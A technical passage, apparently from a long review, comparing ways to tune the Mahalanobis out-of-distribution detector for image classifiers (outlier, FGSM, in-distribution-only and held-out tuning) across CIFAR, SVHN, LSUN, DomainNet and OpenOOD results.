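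Users also can't tell from a near-perfect validation score whether the detector will miss many outliers. The CIFAR-100 ResNet had an AUROC of 99.77% on FGSM images but missed 58% of the house numbers. The SVHN ResNet had a slightly lower AUROC, 99.62%, and missed at most 6% of any outlier set.

### The strength of the attack

A weaker attack would make the negatives harder to detect, but its strength is another setting to choose. Lee and colleagues report that the largest pixel change in an image averaged 0.21 for the DenseNets and 0.25 for the ResNets. A change of 0.21 would be about 54 levels of an 8-bit image if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels if those values had first been divided by a standard deviation of about 0.25.

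The same strength affected the classifiers very differently. Accuracy on the attacked images was 4.86% for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, 20.04% for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and 56.27% for the SVHN DenseNet. The SVHN network thus still classified more than half of the negative examples correctly.

Lee and colleagues give results for only one FGSM strength per network, so it is unknown how much the TNR on outliers depends on that strength. The ResNets received the slightly stronger attack and lost more, but they differ from the DenseNets in so many other ways that this is weak evidence for an effect of strength. A very weak attack would produce negatives almost identical to the ID images, and the regression might then fit accidental differences. The best strength is probably neither very weak nor very strong, and it may vary with the outliers, in which case a user would need outliers to find it.

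## Tuning on in-distribution data alone

FGSM tuning replaces the outliers with attacked images, so it depends on how closely those images resemble real outliers. ID-only tuning avoids this dependence by setting the noise magnitude and layer weights without any negative examples. Hsu and colleagues tested a version of the Mahalanobis detector tuned this way. On six DenseNet pairings, its average TNR at 95% TPR was 80.2%, compared with 87.1% for FGSM tuning and 90.6% for outlier tuning.

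### Equal weights and a rule for the step size

Hsu and colleagues give every layer a weight of 1 and add up the scores. This requires no fitting, but layers with many features dominate the sum.

For the noise magnitude, they pick the value that gives in-distribution validation images the highest total score after the perturbation:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in V} S(\hat x_\varepsilon).$$

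Here $V$ is the validation set, $\hat x_\varepsilon$ is image $x$ after a step of size $\varepsilon$, and $S$ is the detector's score. The rule uses neither class labels nor the TNR and gives one value per network. The six candidates are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Because they are so far apart, the selected value may overshoot the true maximum, so Hsu and colleagues suggest halving it.

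Unlike the 2018 search, this one does not include a step size of zero. The rule would almost never select zero anyway, because a small enough step raises the score of practically any image. It therefore can't show when a detector would work better without the perturbation.

The rationale is ODIN's observation that the perturbation raises ID scores more than outlier scores, which may not hold for a squared distance. The formula for the score within one linear region shows more directly what the rule does. The perturbation adds $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x M(x)\rVert_1 - \varepsilon^2 q(x)$ to the score of each image, so the total is highest at

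$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\sum_{x\in V} \lVert\nabla_x M(x)\rVert_1}{2\sum_{x\in V} q(x)} .$$

With a single image and a single feature, this step moves the image exactly to its class mean. With many images it is a compromise, so some images fall short of their class mean and others overshoot it.

This helps if outliers need a noticeably different step to reach a class mean, as with the slopes of 10 and 2 in the earlier illustration. But suppose an ID image is at distance 1 with a slope of 10, and an outlier is at distance 1.5 with a slope of 15. The best step for the ID image is 0.1, which also takes the outlier exactly to the mean. The step changes their scores from −1 and −2.25 to 0. The perturbation has removed a difference the detector could have used, and this can't be discovered from the ID data alone.

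### How much detection suffers

The table compares the TNR at 95% TPR for the three ways of tuning. The outlier-tuned and FGSM-tuned results come from Lee and colleagues, and the ID-only results from Hsu and colleagues, who averaged them over three training runs.

| Network and training set | Outliers | Outlier-tuned | FGSM-tuned | ID-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.0 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
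| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 62.2 | 43.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 95.5 | 85.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 | 87.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 | 46.2 |
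| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | 82.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | 81.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 | 25.7 |

ID-only tuning did worse than FGSM tuning on nine of the twelve pairings, but much better on two where FGSM tuning had failed badly. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the detector flagged 82.6% of TinyImageNet and 81.8% of LSUN after ID-only tuning, compared with 70.3% and 56.6% after FGSM tuning.

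The three largest losses, however, are all on SVHN's house numbers, and FGSM tuning also lost at least 20 points on each of these pairings. One possible reason is that detecting house numbers requires negative weights on early layers, which equal weights rule out.

Hsu and colleagues trained their own networks, which weakens the comparison. Softmax confidence needs no tuning, so the change in its results roughly indicates how much the different networks matter. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and TinyImageNet, its TNR was 58.9% on Lee and colleagues' network, according to Sastry and Oore, and averaged 47.4% in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. Retraining could therefore explain the Mahalanobis detector's 4-point loss on the same pairing, but it is much less likely to explain the losses of 39 to 66 points on SVHN.

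Both settings also changed at once, so the table can't show whether the noise magnitude or the equal weights caused the loss. Hsu and colleagues report that their perturbation consistently improved or maintained detection, including for the Mahalanobis score. This suggests the equal weights were the cause, but the published comparison averages over eight outlier sets, which could hide worse detection on SVHN.

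It is unclear whether the two additions help with these settings. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the outlier data, the plain final-layer score had a TNR of 54.5% and an AUROC of 93.9% in the 2018 experiments. The ID-only detector, with both additions, had 46.2% and 87.8% on newer networks. The newer networks probably weren't worse for detection in general, because softmax confidence had a higher TNR on them (44.5% against 32.5%).

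The change hurt ODIN more. When Hsu and colleagues fixed its temperature at 1,000 and chose its perturbation step by the same rule, its average TNR on the six DenseNet pairings fell from 71.5% to 53.1%. The ID-only Mahalanobis detector beat this version of ODIN on all six pairings, but it lost to outlier-tuned ODIN on three of them and won on the rest.

Retraining the classifier made better results possible without outliers. Hsu and colleagues also proposed a network that computes each logit as a quotient, with a separate numerator for each class and a shared denominator. They hoped that the denominator would come to reflect whether an input is in-distribution, and used the largest numerator as the score. In their preferred variant, the numerators are cosine similarities. With the DenseNet, this variant had a higher TNR than the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector on five of six pairings.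 With the ResNet, they described the Mahalanobis detector as "slightly better", which is fair for AUROC, but its TNR was 16 points higher on average.

### Cropped images and larger photographs

The good ID-only results on TinyImageNet and LSUN come from the resized versions, which contain artificial noise. Results on cropped LSUN images are much worse. The last column of the table shows Sastry and Oore's results for the outlier-tuned detector on the same cropped set.

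| Network and training set | Resized LSUN, ID-only | Cropped LSUN, ID-only | Cropped LSUN, outlier-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.8 | 27.7 | 64.8 |

Equal weights let early layers affect every decision, so the ID-only detector probably benefits from resizing noise as well. ODIN uses only the softmax output, and its results differed much less between resized and cropped images. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ID-only ODIN flagged 64.0% of the resized images and 53.0% of the cropped ones, beating the Mahalanobis detector on the cropped set by 21 points.

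The outlier-tuned figure for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet is a surprisingly low 48.2%, below the 51.8% for softmax confidence on the same network, even though tuning used other cropped LSUN images. On cropped LSUN, access to outliers seems to have helped the ResNets a great deal but the DenseNets only inconsistently.

Hsu and colleagues then tried larger and more varied images from DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings covering 345 classes. They trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 classes. The outliers were photographs of the other 172 classes, or pictures of any of the 345 classes in other styles. The table gives AUROCs for ID-only detectors, and the TNR for the Mahalanobis detector.

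| Outliers | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 5.1 |
| Sketches, same classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 7.3 |
| Infographics, same classes | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 21.6 |
| Quick drawings, same classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 3.4 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 100 |

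The Mahalanobis detector was close to chance on new classes photographed in the same style. This case probably matters most for many users, since deployed classifiers often receive ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects. On quick drawings, the detector's TNR at 95% TPR was below the 5% that flagging images at random would achieve.

The early layers may again be part of the reason. New photographs have much the same colours and textures as the training ones, so early-layer distances would mostly add random variation to the sum. But Hsu and colleagues did not test the outlier-tuned detector or the plain final-layer score on DomainNet, so the failure might come from the equal weights, the perturbation or the distance itself.

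### Other rules for combining layers

Equal weights are only the simplest rule that needs no outliers. The detector of Sastry and Oore, which checks whether channels vary together as they did in training, also produces one number per layer. Before adding these deviations, it divides each by its average over ID validation images:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}_V[\delta_\ell]} .$$

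Here $\delta_\ell(x)$ is the deviation at layer $\ell$, and the validation images are a random tenth of the images not used in training.

Its results suggest that intermediate layers can help detect SVHN images without labelled SVHN examples. It flagged 89.3% of SVHN images with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and 80.8% with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, compared with 43.3% and 25.7% for the ID-only Mahalanobis detector, although the trained networks were different. It averaged a TNR of 95.4% over the twelve pairings in the earlier table, compared with 92.5% for the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector.

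The detector was weak when CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks. It flagged 32.9% of them with the ResNet and 26.7% with the DenseNet, while softmax confidence flagged 33.3% and 40.3%. The outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector flagged more than either method with the ResNet (41.6%) and fewer than either with the DenseNet (14.5%).

When Sastry and Oore removed the division by layer averages, the mean TNR (excluding the pairings of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100) fell from 95.7% to 90.4%. Most of the difference came from the CIFAR-100 ResNet, whose TNR on LSUN fell from 97.0% to 62.4%.

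One variant in these tests is closer to the 2018 detector. For each channel, it squares the difference from the class average and divides by the variance, then sums the results. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, although it uses powers of the channel responses instead of simple averages. Its mean TNR was 86.6% with division by layer averages and 77.3% without it. A similar change might therefore improve the equal-weight Mahalanobis detector.

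Dividing each layer's Mahalanobis distance by its average would give layers with fewer features more influence on the sum. For Gaussian features, the squared distance at a layer with $d$ features would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is about 0.18 for 64 features and 0.06 for 512, so the smaller layer would dominate. An outlier three standard deviations above average at the smaller layer alone would be 2.8 standard deviations above average in the total, compared with 1.0 for an equally extreme outlier at the larger layer alone. The plain sum has the opposite bias, and dividing by the standard deviation avoids both.

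Another approach converts each layer's distance into a p-value, the share of ID validation images that lie at least as far from their class means. This removes any difference in scale between layers, whether or not the features are Gaussian. The p-values can then be combined, for example by multiplying them, as in Fisher's method, or more simply by using only the smallest.

The choice affects which outliers the detector finds. Suppose two layers have independent Gaussian distances. One image's distance is three standard deviations above average at the first layer and average at the second. Another image's distance is 1.5 standard deviations above average at both. The table shows the share of ID images that would look at least as unusual as each of these images under each rule.

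| Rule | 3 deviations out at one layer | 1.5 deviations out at both |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rescaled distances | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Fisher's method | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Smallest p-value | 0.3% | 12.9% |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the first two rules flag both images, and the smallest-p-value rule flags only the first. That rule suits outliers that stand out at one layer, whichever it is. The layers of a real network are correlated, so the textbook thresholds for these tests would be wrong, but one can set the threshold from the combined values of ID images instead.

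P-values can also help catch outliers that lie unusually close to the class means. A two-sided p-value is small when a distance is either unusually large or unusually small. If images of house numbers are closer to the class means in an early layer than almost any training image, a two-sided test would flag them even if no house numbers were used to build it. However, it would give slightly weaker evidence than a one-sided test against outliers that lie far from the class means.

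### Treating some of the training classes as outliers

A user could also hold out some of the training classes and use their images as outliers. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general tuning method in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They pick a few classes at random, train a copy of the classifier on the remaining classes, and use images of the excluded classes as outliers for this copy. They repeat this with different random choices and search for the detector settings that work best on average. The final detector applies those settings to the original network, trained on every class.

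The number of excluded classes also has to be chosen. With too few, the artificial outliers lack variety, and with too many, the copies differ too much from the original network. Mondal and colleagues try several numbers and compare them on freshly sampled images. This requires training 50 networks for CIFAR-10, leaving out one to five classes, and 80 for CIFAR-100, leaving out five to forty.

Mondal and colleagues tested five detectors, but not the Mahalanobis detector. Three have a single setting. The other two, VRA and PLF, reshape the features with a function that has three or seven settings. For comparison, they also tuned each detector on FGSM images and on images of Gaussian noise.

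Tuning on excluded classes worked best for VRA and PLF, the two detectors with more settings. On the CIFAR networks, each had its highest AUROC with this method on ten of twelve pairings. For VRA on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC was 91.5% with excluded classes, 88.9% with FGSM images and 74.7% with noise. Results for the single-setting detectors were mixed, and for one of them, ASH, tuning on FGSM images was better on five of the six CIFAR-10 pairings.

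The method's average AUROC was at most about 3.4 points lower than with tuning on a designated set of real outliers, and it was sometimes higher. The largest drop, from 95.3% to 91.9%, was for PLF on ImageNet with outliers that differ strongly from the training data.

One could fit the Mahalanobis detector's noise magnitude and layer weights the same way. The excluded classes come from the same source as the rest of the training data, so their images have the same resolution, processing and general style. Early-layer features would probably differ little between the two groups, and the regression would rely mainly on later layers. Such weights might suit a user who expects new objects in familiar-looking photographs, as in the DomainNet experiment. They would be less likely to work on SVHN, where the best weights for early layers seem quite different.

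In the closest test so far, Lee and Kang (*Dataset identity, not novelty*, 2026) tried the method on CIFAR-100 with MahaVar, a different Mahalanobis-based detector that uses only final-layer features and has one constant to tune. When they chose the constant using excluded classes, MahaVar did worse than a similar score with no constant. The chosen value also varied about tenfold depending on which classes they excluded.

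That instability may also affect the 2018 detector, which has more settings to fit. But the evidence comes from one constant on one training set, and that constant is unrelated to input perturbation or layer weights. Mondal and colleagues average over many random choices of classes partly to reduce this kind of variation, and they found the largest benefits for detectors with several settings. The method remains untested for tuning the noise magnitude and layer weights.

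### Dropping both additions

The remaining option is to drop the perturbation and the layer ensemble, which leaves nothing to tune. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ does this. It computes the Mahalanobis score from the final layer alone, after rescaling the feature vectors to length one.

MahaVar adds one more piece of information, the variance of an image's distances to the different classes. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot. An outlier may be at a similar distance from all of them. If $d_c(x)$ is the squared distance to class $c$, the detector computes

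$$\min_c d_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x),$$

and higher values mean a less familiar image. The constant $\alpha$ here is not a layer weight. It sets how much the variance counts relative to the nearest distance.

Lee and Kang point out that the right value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the features. Suppose one image has a nearest squared distance of 3 and a variance of 4, and another has 2 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, subtracting $\alpha$ times the variance from the distance gives 1 and 1.5, so the second image looks less familiar. If every feature were half as large, the squared distances would shrink by a factor of four and the variances by a factor of sixteen. The results would be about 0.63 and 0.47, reversing the order. A published $\alpha$ may therefore work badly for someone who estimates the covariance matrix differently.

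To avoid the constant, Lee and Kang use the logarithm of a ratio, which they call VarRatio:

$$\log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x).$$

Rescaling the features adds the same amount to every image's score, so the order of the images stays the same. In the two-image illustration, the scores are $\log(3/4)$ and $\log 2$, and rescaling raises both by $\log 4$.

Lee and Kang tested 17 networks, 11 trained on ImageNet and 6 on CIFAR-100, and VarRatio did better than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of them. Its average AUROC was 89.13% on ImageNet and 80.84% on CIFAR-100. Tuning MahaVar's constant on a separate set of real outliers instead made almost no difference to the averages, which were 89.40% and 80.74%.

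## Tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another

A user with some outliers can tune on them and hope the settings also work for outliers from other sources. Lee and colleagues' outlier-tuned results from 2018 don't test this, because they tuned each detector on the same outlier dataset they tested it on. In later experiments, the Mahalanobis detector often did much worse when the two datasets differed. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 94.0% when tuned on the test outlier dataset and 73.2% when tuned on a different one. Softmax confidence, which needs no tuning, averaged 76.6%.

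### The three-dataset protocol

Shafaei and colleagues proposed a protocol called OD-test, which uses different outlier datasets for tuning and testing. The protocol first trains a classifier on an ID dataset, such as CIFAR-10. It then tunes all the detector's settings, including its threshold, on other ID images and images from one outlier dataset, such as LSUN. The test mixes new ID images with images from a different outlier dataset, such as SVHN. The protocol repeats this for every suitable choice of datasets and averages the results.

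The 2018 experiments use three outlier sets per network, which gives nine ways to pick one set for tuning and one for testing. The outlier-tuned results cover the three pairs that use the same dataset for both, and OD-test uses the other six.

Shafaei and colleagues measured accuracy on equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can fall because the detector ranks the new outliers wrongly, or because a threshold chosen with one outlier set doesn't suit another. The second problem matters less for the Mahalanobis detector because its threshold can be set using in-distribution images alone.

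The ordinary networks that had separated two datasets almost perfectly had an average accuracy of only 68%, over 308 combinations of three datasets, when a third dataset supplied the outliers. Shafaei and colleagues also found that the usual two-dataset evaluation overestimated methods more when they had more freedom to adapt to the outliers. ODIN, which has only a temperature, a step size and a threshold to tune, did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

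They did not test the Mahalanobis detector. It has a step size and one weight per layer to fit, so it would probably lose more performance than ODIN but less than a method that fits a whole network.

### The Mahalanobis detector under this protocol

In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) ran the missing test with Lee and colleagues' released code. They replaced accuracy with AUROC and added more outlier sets, including SVHN, LSUN and photographs of food. They used a DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet, which has many more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet.

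The table averages each network's AUROCs over the 12 or 13 outlier sets, using the individual results in *Supplementary Material to "Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity"*. "Same set" means tuning used images from the outlier set under test, and "other sets" means tuning used images from a different outlier set.

| Network and training set | Softmax confidence | ODIN, same set | ODIN, other sets | Mahalanobis, same set | Mahalanobis, other sets | Mahalanobis, FGSM-tuned |
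|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 91.5 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 73.2 | 91.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.3 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 96.6 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

The Mahalanobis detector lost 6 and 21 points on the DenseNets, which put it below softmax confidence on both. On the Wide ResNets it lost 2 and 10 points but stayed ahead of softmax confidence. ODIN lost between 2 and 7 points, less than the Mahalanobis detector on three of the four networks. This mostly fits Shafaei and colleagues' earlier finding that methods with more to fit lose more.

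Results varied widely around the averages. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the AUROC on SVHN was 98.9% when the detector was tuned on SVHN, and averaged 82.9% across the other tuning sets, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. For the standard deviation to be that large with that average, at least one tuning set must have given an AUROC below 50%, which means the detector tended to rate SVHN's house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

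Results were better when the tuning set resembled the test set. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Techapanurak and colleagues found that the best tuning sets for detecting resized TinyImageNet included resized LSUN, Gaussian noise and iSUN, a set of scene photographs from the same ODIN files. The best ones for detecting Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, were handwritten digits and printed letters. Gaussian noise can stand in for TinyImageNet objects during tuning, which supports the suspicion that the detector recognises these images by their resizing noise.

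FGSM tuning was usually safer than tuning on an unrelated outlier set. Its average was 5 to 18 points higher on three of the four networks and 0.4 points lower on the other. A user whose outliers have little in common with the ones they expect to meet might do better to tune on attacked ID images instead. However, the supplementary material describes FGSM tuning as unstable, because it works well for some outlier sets and badly for others. Results also differed between repeated experiments on the 2018 networks, which is another reason for caution.

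Food photographs were difficult for the detector however it was tuned, so poor transfer explains only part of its failures. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, its AUROC on the Food-101 dataset was 67.1% even after tuning on that dataset, compared with 84.4% for softmax confidence. On the Wide ResNets, the outlier-tuned detector did slightly better than softmax confidence.

### How a black frame changed the results

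The supplementary material also reports that every cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN image distributed with ODIN has a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake. Techapanurak and colleagues ran their experiments with and without the frame.

They expected the frame to make outliers easier to detect. ODIN, when tuned on the test set, did have a higher AUROC with the frame in all eight comparisons, but the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector did worse with it in seven of the eight. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on cropped LSUN was 80.5% with the frame and 91.1% without it. If Sastry and Oore, and Hsu and colleagues, used the same files, the frame may explain some of their weak results on cropped LSUN.

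The frame also mattered when only the tuning images had it. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the average AUROC on SVHN was 82.9% when the tuning sets included the two unframed cropped sets, and 72.2% when they included the framed versions instead. If the other nine tuning sets gave the same results both times, then adding a thin black frame to the two cropped sets lowered their average AUROC on the same SVHN images by about 60 points.

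Techapanurak and colleagues proposed changing the classifier to avoid this problem. Their last layer computes the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and each class's weight vector, and the largest cosine is the score. The method therefore has nothing to tune on outliers. In 47 of 49 comparisons, its AUROC was higher than that of the Mahalanobis detector tuned on other outlier sets. However, the network must be trained with the new layer, and its classification accuracy fell by up to 2.5 percentage points.

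### Results on two shared benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 detection methods on common networks and datasets. It lists the plain Mahalanobis detector as MDS and the layer ensemble as MDSEns. Its near-OOD sets resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, while its far-OOD sets, such as digits and textures, are usually easier to detect. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. The table gives average AUROCs.

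| Training set | Outliers | Softmax confidence | MDS | MDSEns | Sastry and Oore's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 84.2 | 60.4 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 89.7 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 61.9 | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 74.7 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
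| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0 | 55.4 | 49.7 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2 | 74.3 | 67.5 | 79.7 |

The layer ensemble did worse than the plain version in every row, and both did worse than softmax confidence. This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 results, in which the ensemble added 37 points of TNR on SVHN.

The difference in tuning is one possible reason. The general rule in OpenOOD is to choose a method's settings by their AUROC on validation images whose classes do not appear among the test outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the validation outliers are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 reserved classes. For the ImageNet networks, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. If the noise magnitude and layer weights of MDSEns followed this rule, the CIFAR detectors had to detect digits and textures with weights fitted on photographs of objects.

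This would still be an easier test than OD-test, because the test outliers include the remaining TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O images. The detector would be tested on new classes from a source used for tuning, as well as on images from new sources.

Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation. Sastry and Oore's detector, which uses intermediate layers but needs no outliers for tuning, did very well on the 2018 pairings, but it too did worse than softmax confidence in every row of this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets because their artefacts make detection trivial, and added outliers that look more like the training data. Both changes would hurt a detector that relies on texture and noise in early layers, no matter how its settings were chosen.

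On one benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for medical images, the layer ensemble had an average AUROC of 91.8% on near-OOD images and 100% on far-OOD images, compared with 63.2% and 90.9% for the plain version. A nearest-neighbour detector had a near-OOD AUROC of 61.6%. The ensemble's AUROC was almost 100% on five of the seven near-OOD sets, but only 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two.

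The same benchmark includes images that still count as in-distribution but look different from the training images. The ensemble separated these from ordinary in-distribution images with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 58.6% for the plain version. It seems to respond strongly to changes in appearance, even when the content is familiar. This could be useful if a hospital wants a warning whenever the look of its images changes, but it would be a nuisance if the classifier handles the new images well.

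The contrast between the two collections may come from how their outliers differ from the training data. Early layers should help when outliers have a distinctive colour or texture, but add mostly random variation when outliers are ordinary photographs of new objects. The medical result doesn't show how well layer weights transfer, because it would also depend on the images used to tune the weights.

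### Fitting a score with one dataset held out

Lee and Kang measured how much a detector gains from being fitted on outliers from the test dataset. They split each outlier dataset in half and fitted the same kind of score in two ways. In the "seen" condition, they fitted the score on ID images and one half of an outlier dataset, then tested it on the other half. In the "held-out" condition, they fitted it on the same ID images and half of every other outlier dataset. Both conditions used the same test images, so any gap in AUROC comes from the outliers used for fitting.

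They ran this on 11 public ImageNet networks with five outlier sets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six outlier sets. Most of the scores were weighted sums fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. This is similar in form to the logistic regression that Lee and colleagues used for the layer weights.

The inputs to the sum ranged from a few summaries of an image's distances to the classes, in the smallest sets, to the full standardised feature vector, in the largest. The four-input set contained the log of the distance to the nearest class, a combination of the two nearest distances, a smoothed version of the nearest distance, and the length of the standardised feature vector. The table gives average AUROCs, with VarRatio, the paper's score that requires no fitting, for comparison.

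| Inputs | ImageNet, seen | ImageNet, held out | Gap | CIFAR-100, seen | CIFAR-100, held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0 |
| 4 summaries | 89.51 | 88.30 | 1.21 | 82.16 | 79.64 | 2.52 |
| 13 summaries | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| Full feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |

With four inputs, the fitted score beats VarRatio on both benchmarks in the seen condition but loses to it on both in the held-out condition. A developer who checked the fit only on new images from the same outlier dataset would conclude that fitting had helped, even though it had made detection slightly worse for other outliers.

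Fitting on outliers can still be worthwhile. On ImageNet, the full feature vector gave the best held-out result, 2.5 points above VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of fit scored 14 points above VarRatio on seen outlier sets but 6 points below it on unseen ones. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, its TNR dropped from 73.8% on seen sets to 20.2% on unseen ones.

The gap depended surprisingly little on the number of fitted parameters. Lee and Kang replaced the weighted sum of 13 summaries with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters, which raised the gap on ImageNet from 1.94 to 3.55 points and left the held-out AUROC almost unchanged. Replacing the 13 summaries with 13 random combinations of the features, still with only 13 weights, raised the gap to 10.92 points.

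It mattered more whether the inputs revealed which class an image was near. Suppose the outliers are photographs of one fabric, and most happen to lie near the class "leopard". A fit that can use the distance to "leopard" will learn a rule that detects this fabric well but is useless for other outliers. A fit given only the distance to the nearest class, and not which class that is, can't learn such a rule.

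Lee and Kang tested this by giving the same regression an image's class distances in two forms, listed by class or sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting keeps the numbers but removes which class each belongs to. In both cases they reduced the list to 13 random combinations. The gap on ImageNet was 11.45 points for the unsorted distances and 2.27 for the sorted ones. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.83 and 5.65, respectively.

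Fitting on more outlier datasets reduced the gap but did not remove it. With the complete list of sorted distances on CIFAR-100, the held-out AUROC rose from 76.4% after fitting on one other dataset to 80.0% after fitting on all five, and the gap shrank from 10.45 to 6.83 points. This supports Shafaei and colleagues' advice to tune on as wide a variety of outliers as possible.

### A formula for the gap

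For a weighted sum, the gap depends on how far the outliers lie from the ID data and on whether different outlier sets lie in the same direction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID input to the average input for outlier dataset $t$, where "input" means whatever numbers the fitted score uses. Let $\Sigma$ now be the covariance matrix of those inputs, which Lee and Kang assume is the same for ID images and outliers. A score with weights $w$ separates the two groups by

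$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}} .$$

This quantity, $d'$ (read "d prime"), is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations of the score. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt 2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

A fit that sees dataset $t$ chooses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$, which are the best possible for that dataset. Substituting them gives

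$$d'_{\text{seen}} = \sqrt{\Delta_t^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert .$$

This length is the Mahalanobis distance between the average outlier and the average ID image. A fit that sees only the other datasets chooses $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$ instead, where $\bar\Delta$ is their average displacement. Its weights point in a direction that differs from the best one by an angle $\theta_t$, so only part of the length counts:

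$$d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t, \qquad d'_{\text{seen}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

The angle is also measured after standardising by $\Sigma$. If all outlier sets differ from the ID data in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and there is no gap. The table shows the effect of a falling cosine on a dataset at length 2.

| $\cos\theta_t$ | $d'$ when held out | AUROC when held out |
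|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 92.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 89.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 71.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 38.9% |

The cosines of 0.9 and 0.4 are realistic. On the ImageNet networks, Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.910 for inputs that don't reveal which class is near, and 0.418 for inputs that do.

The formula also explains how a fit can separate outliers better and still lose less separation on unseen ones. With 13 inputs, the summaries had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, while random combinations of features averaged 0.55 and 0.403. Multiplying each average length by one minus the average cosine predicts gaps in $d'$ of about 0.18 for the summaries and 0.33 for the random combinations, close to the measured gaps of 0.17 and 0.41.

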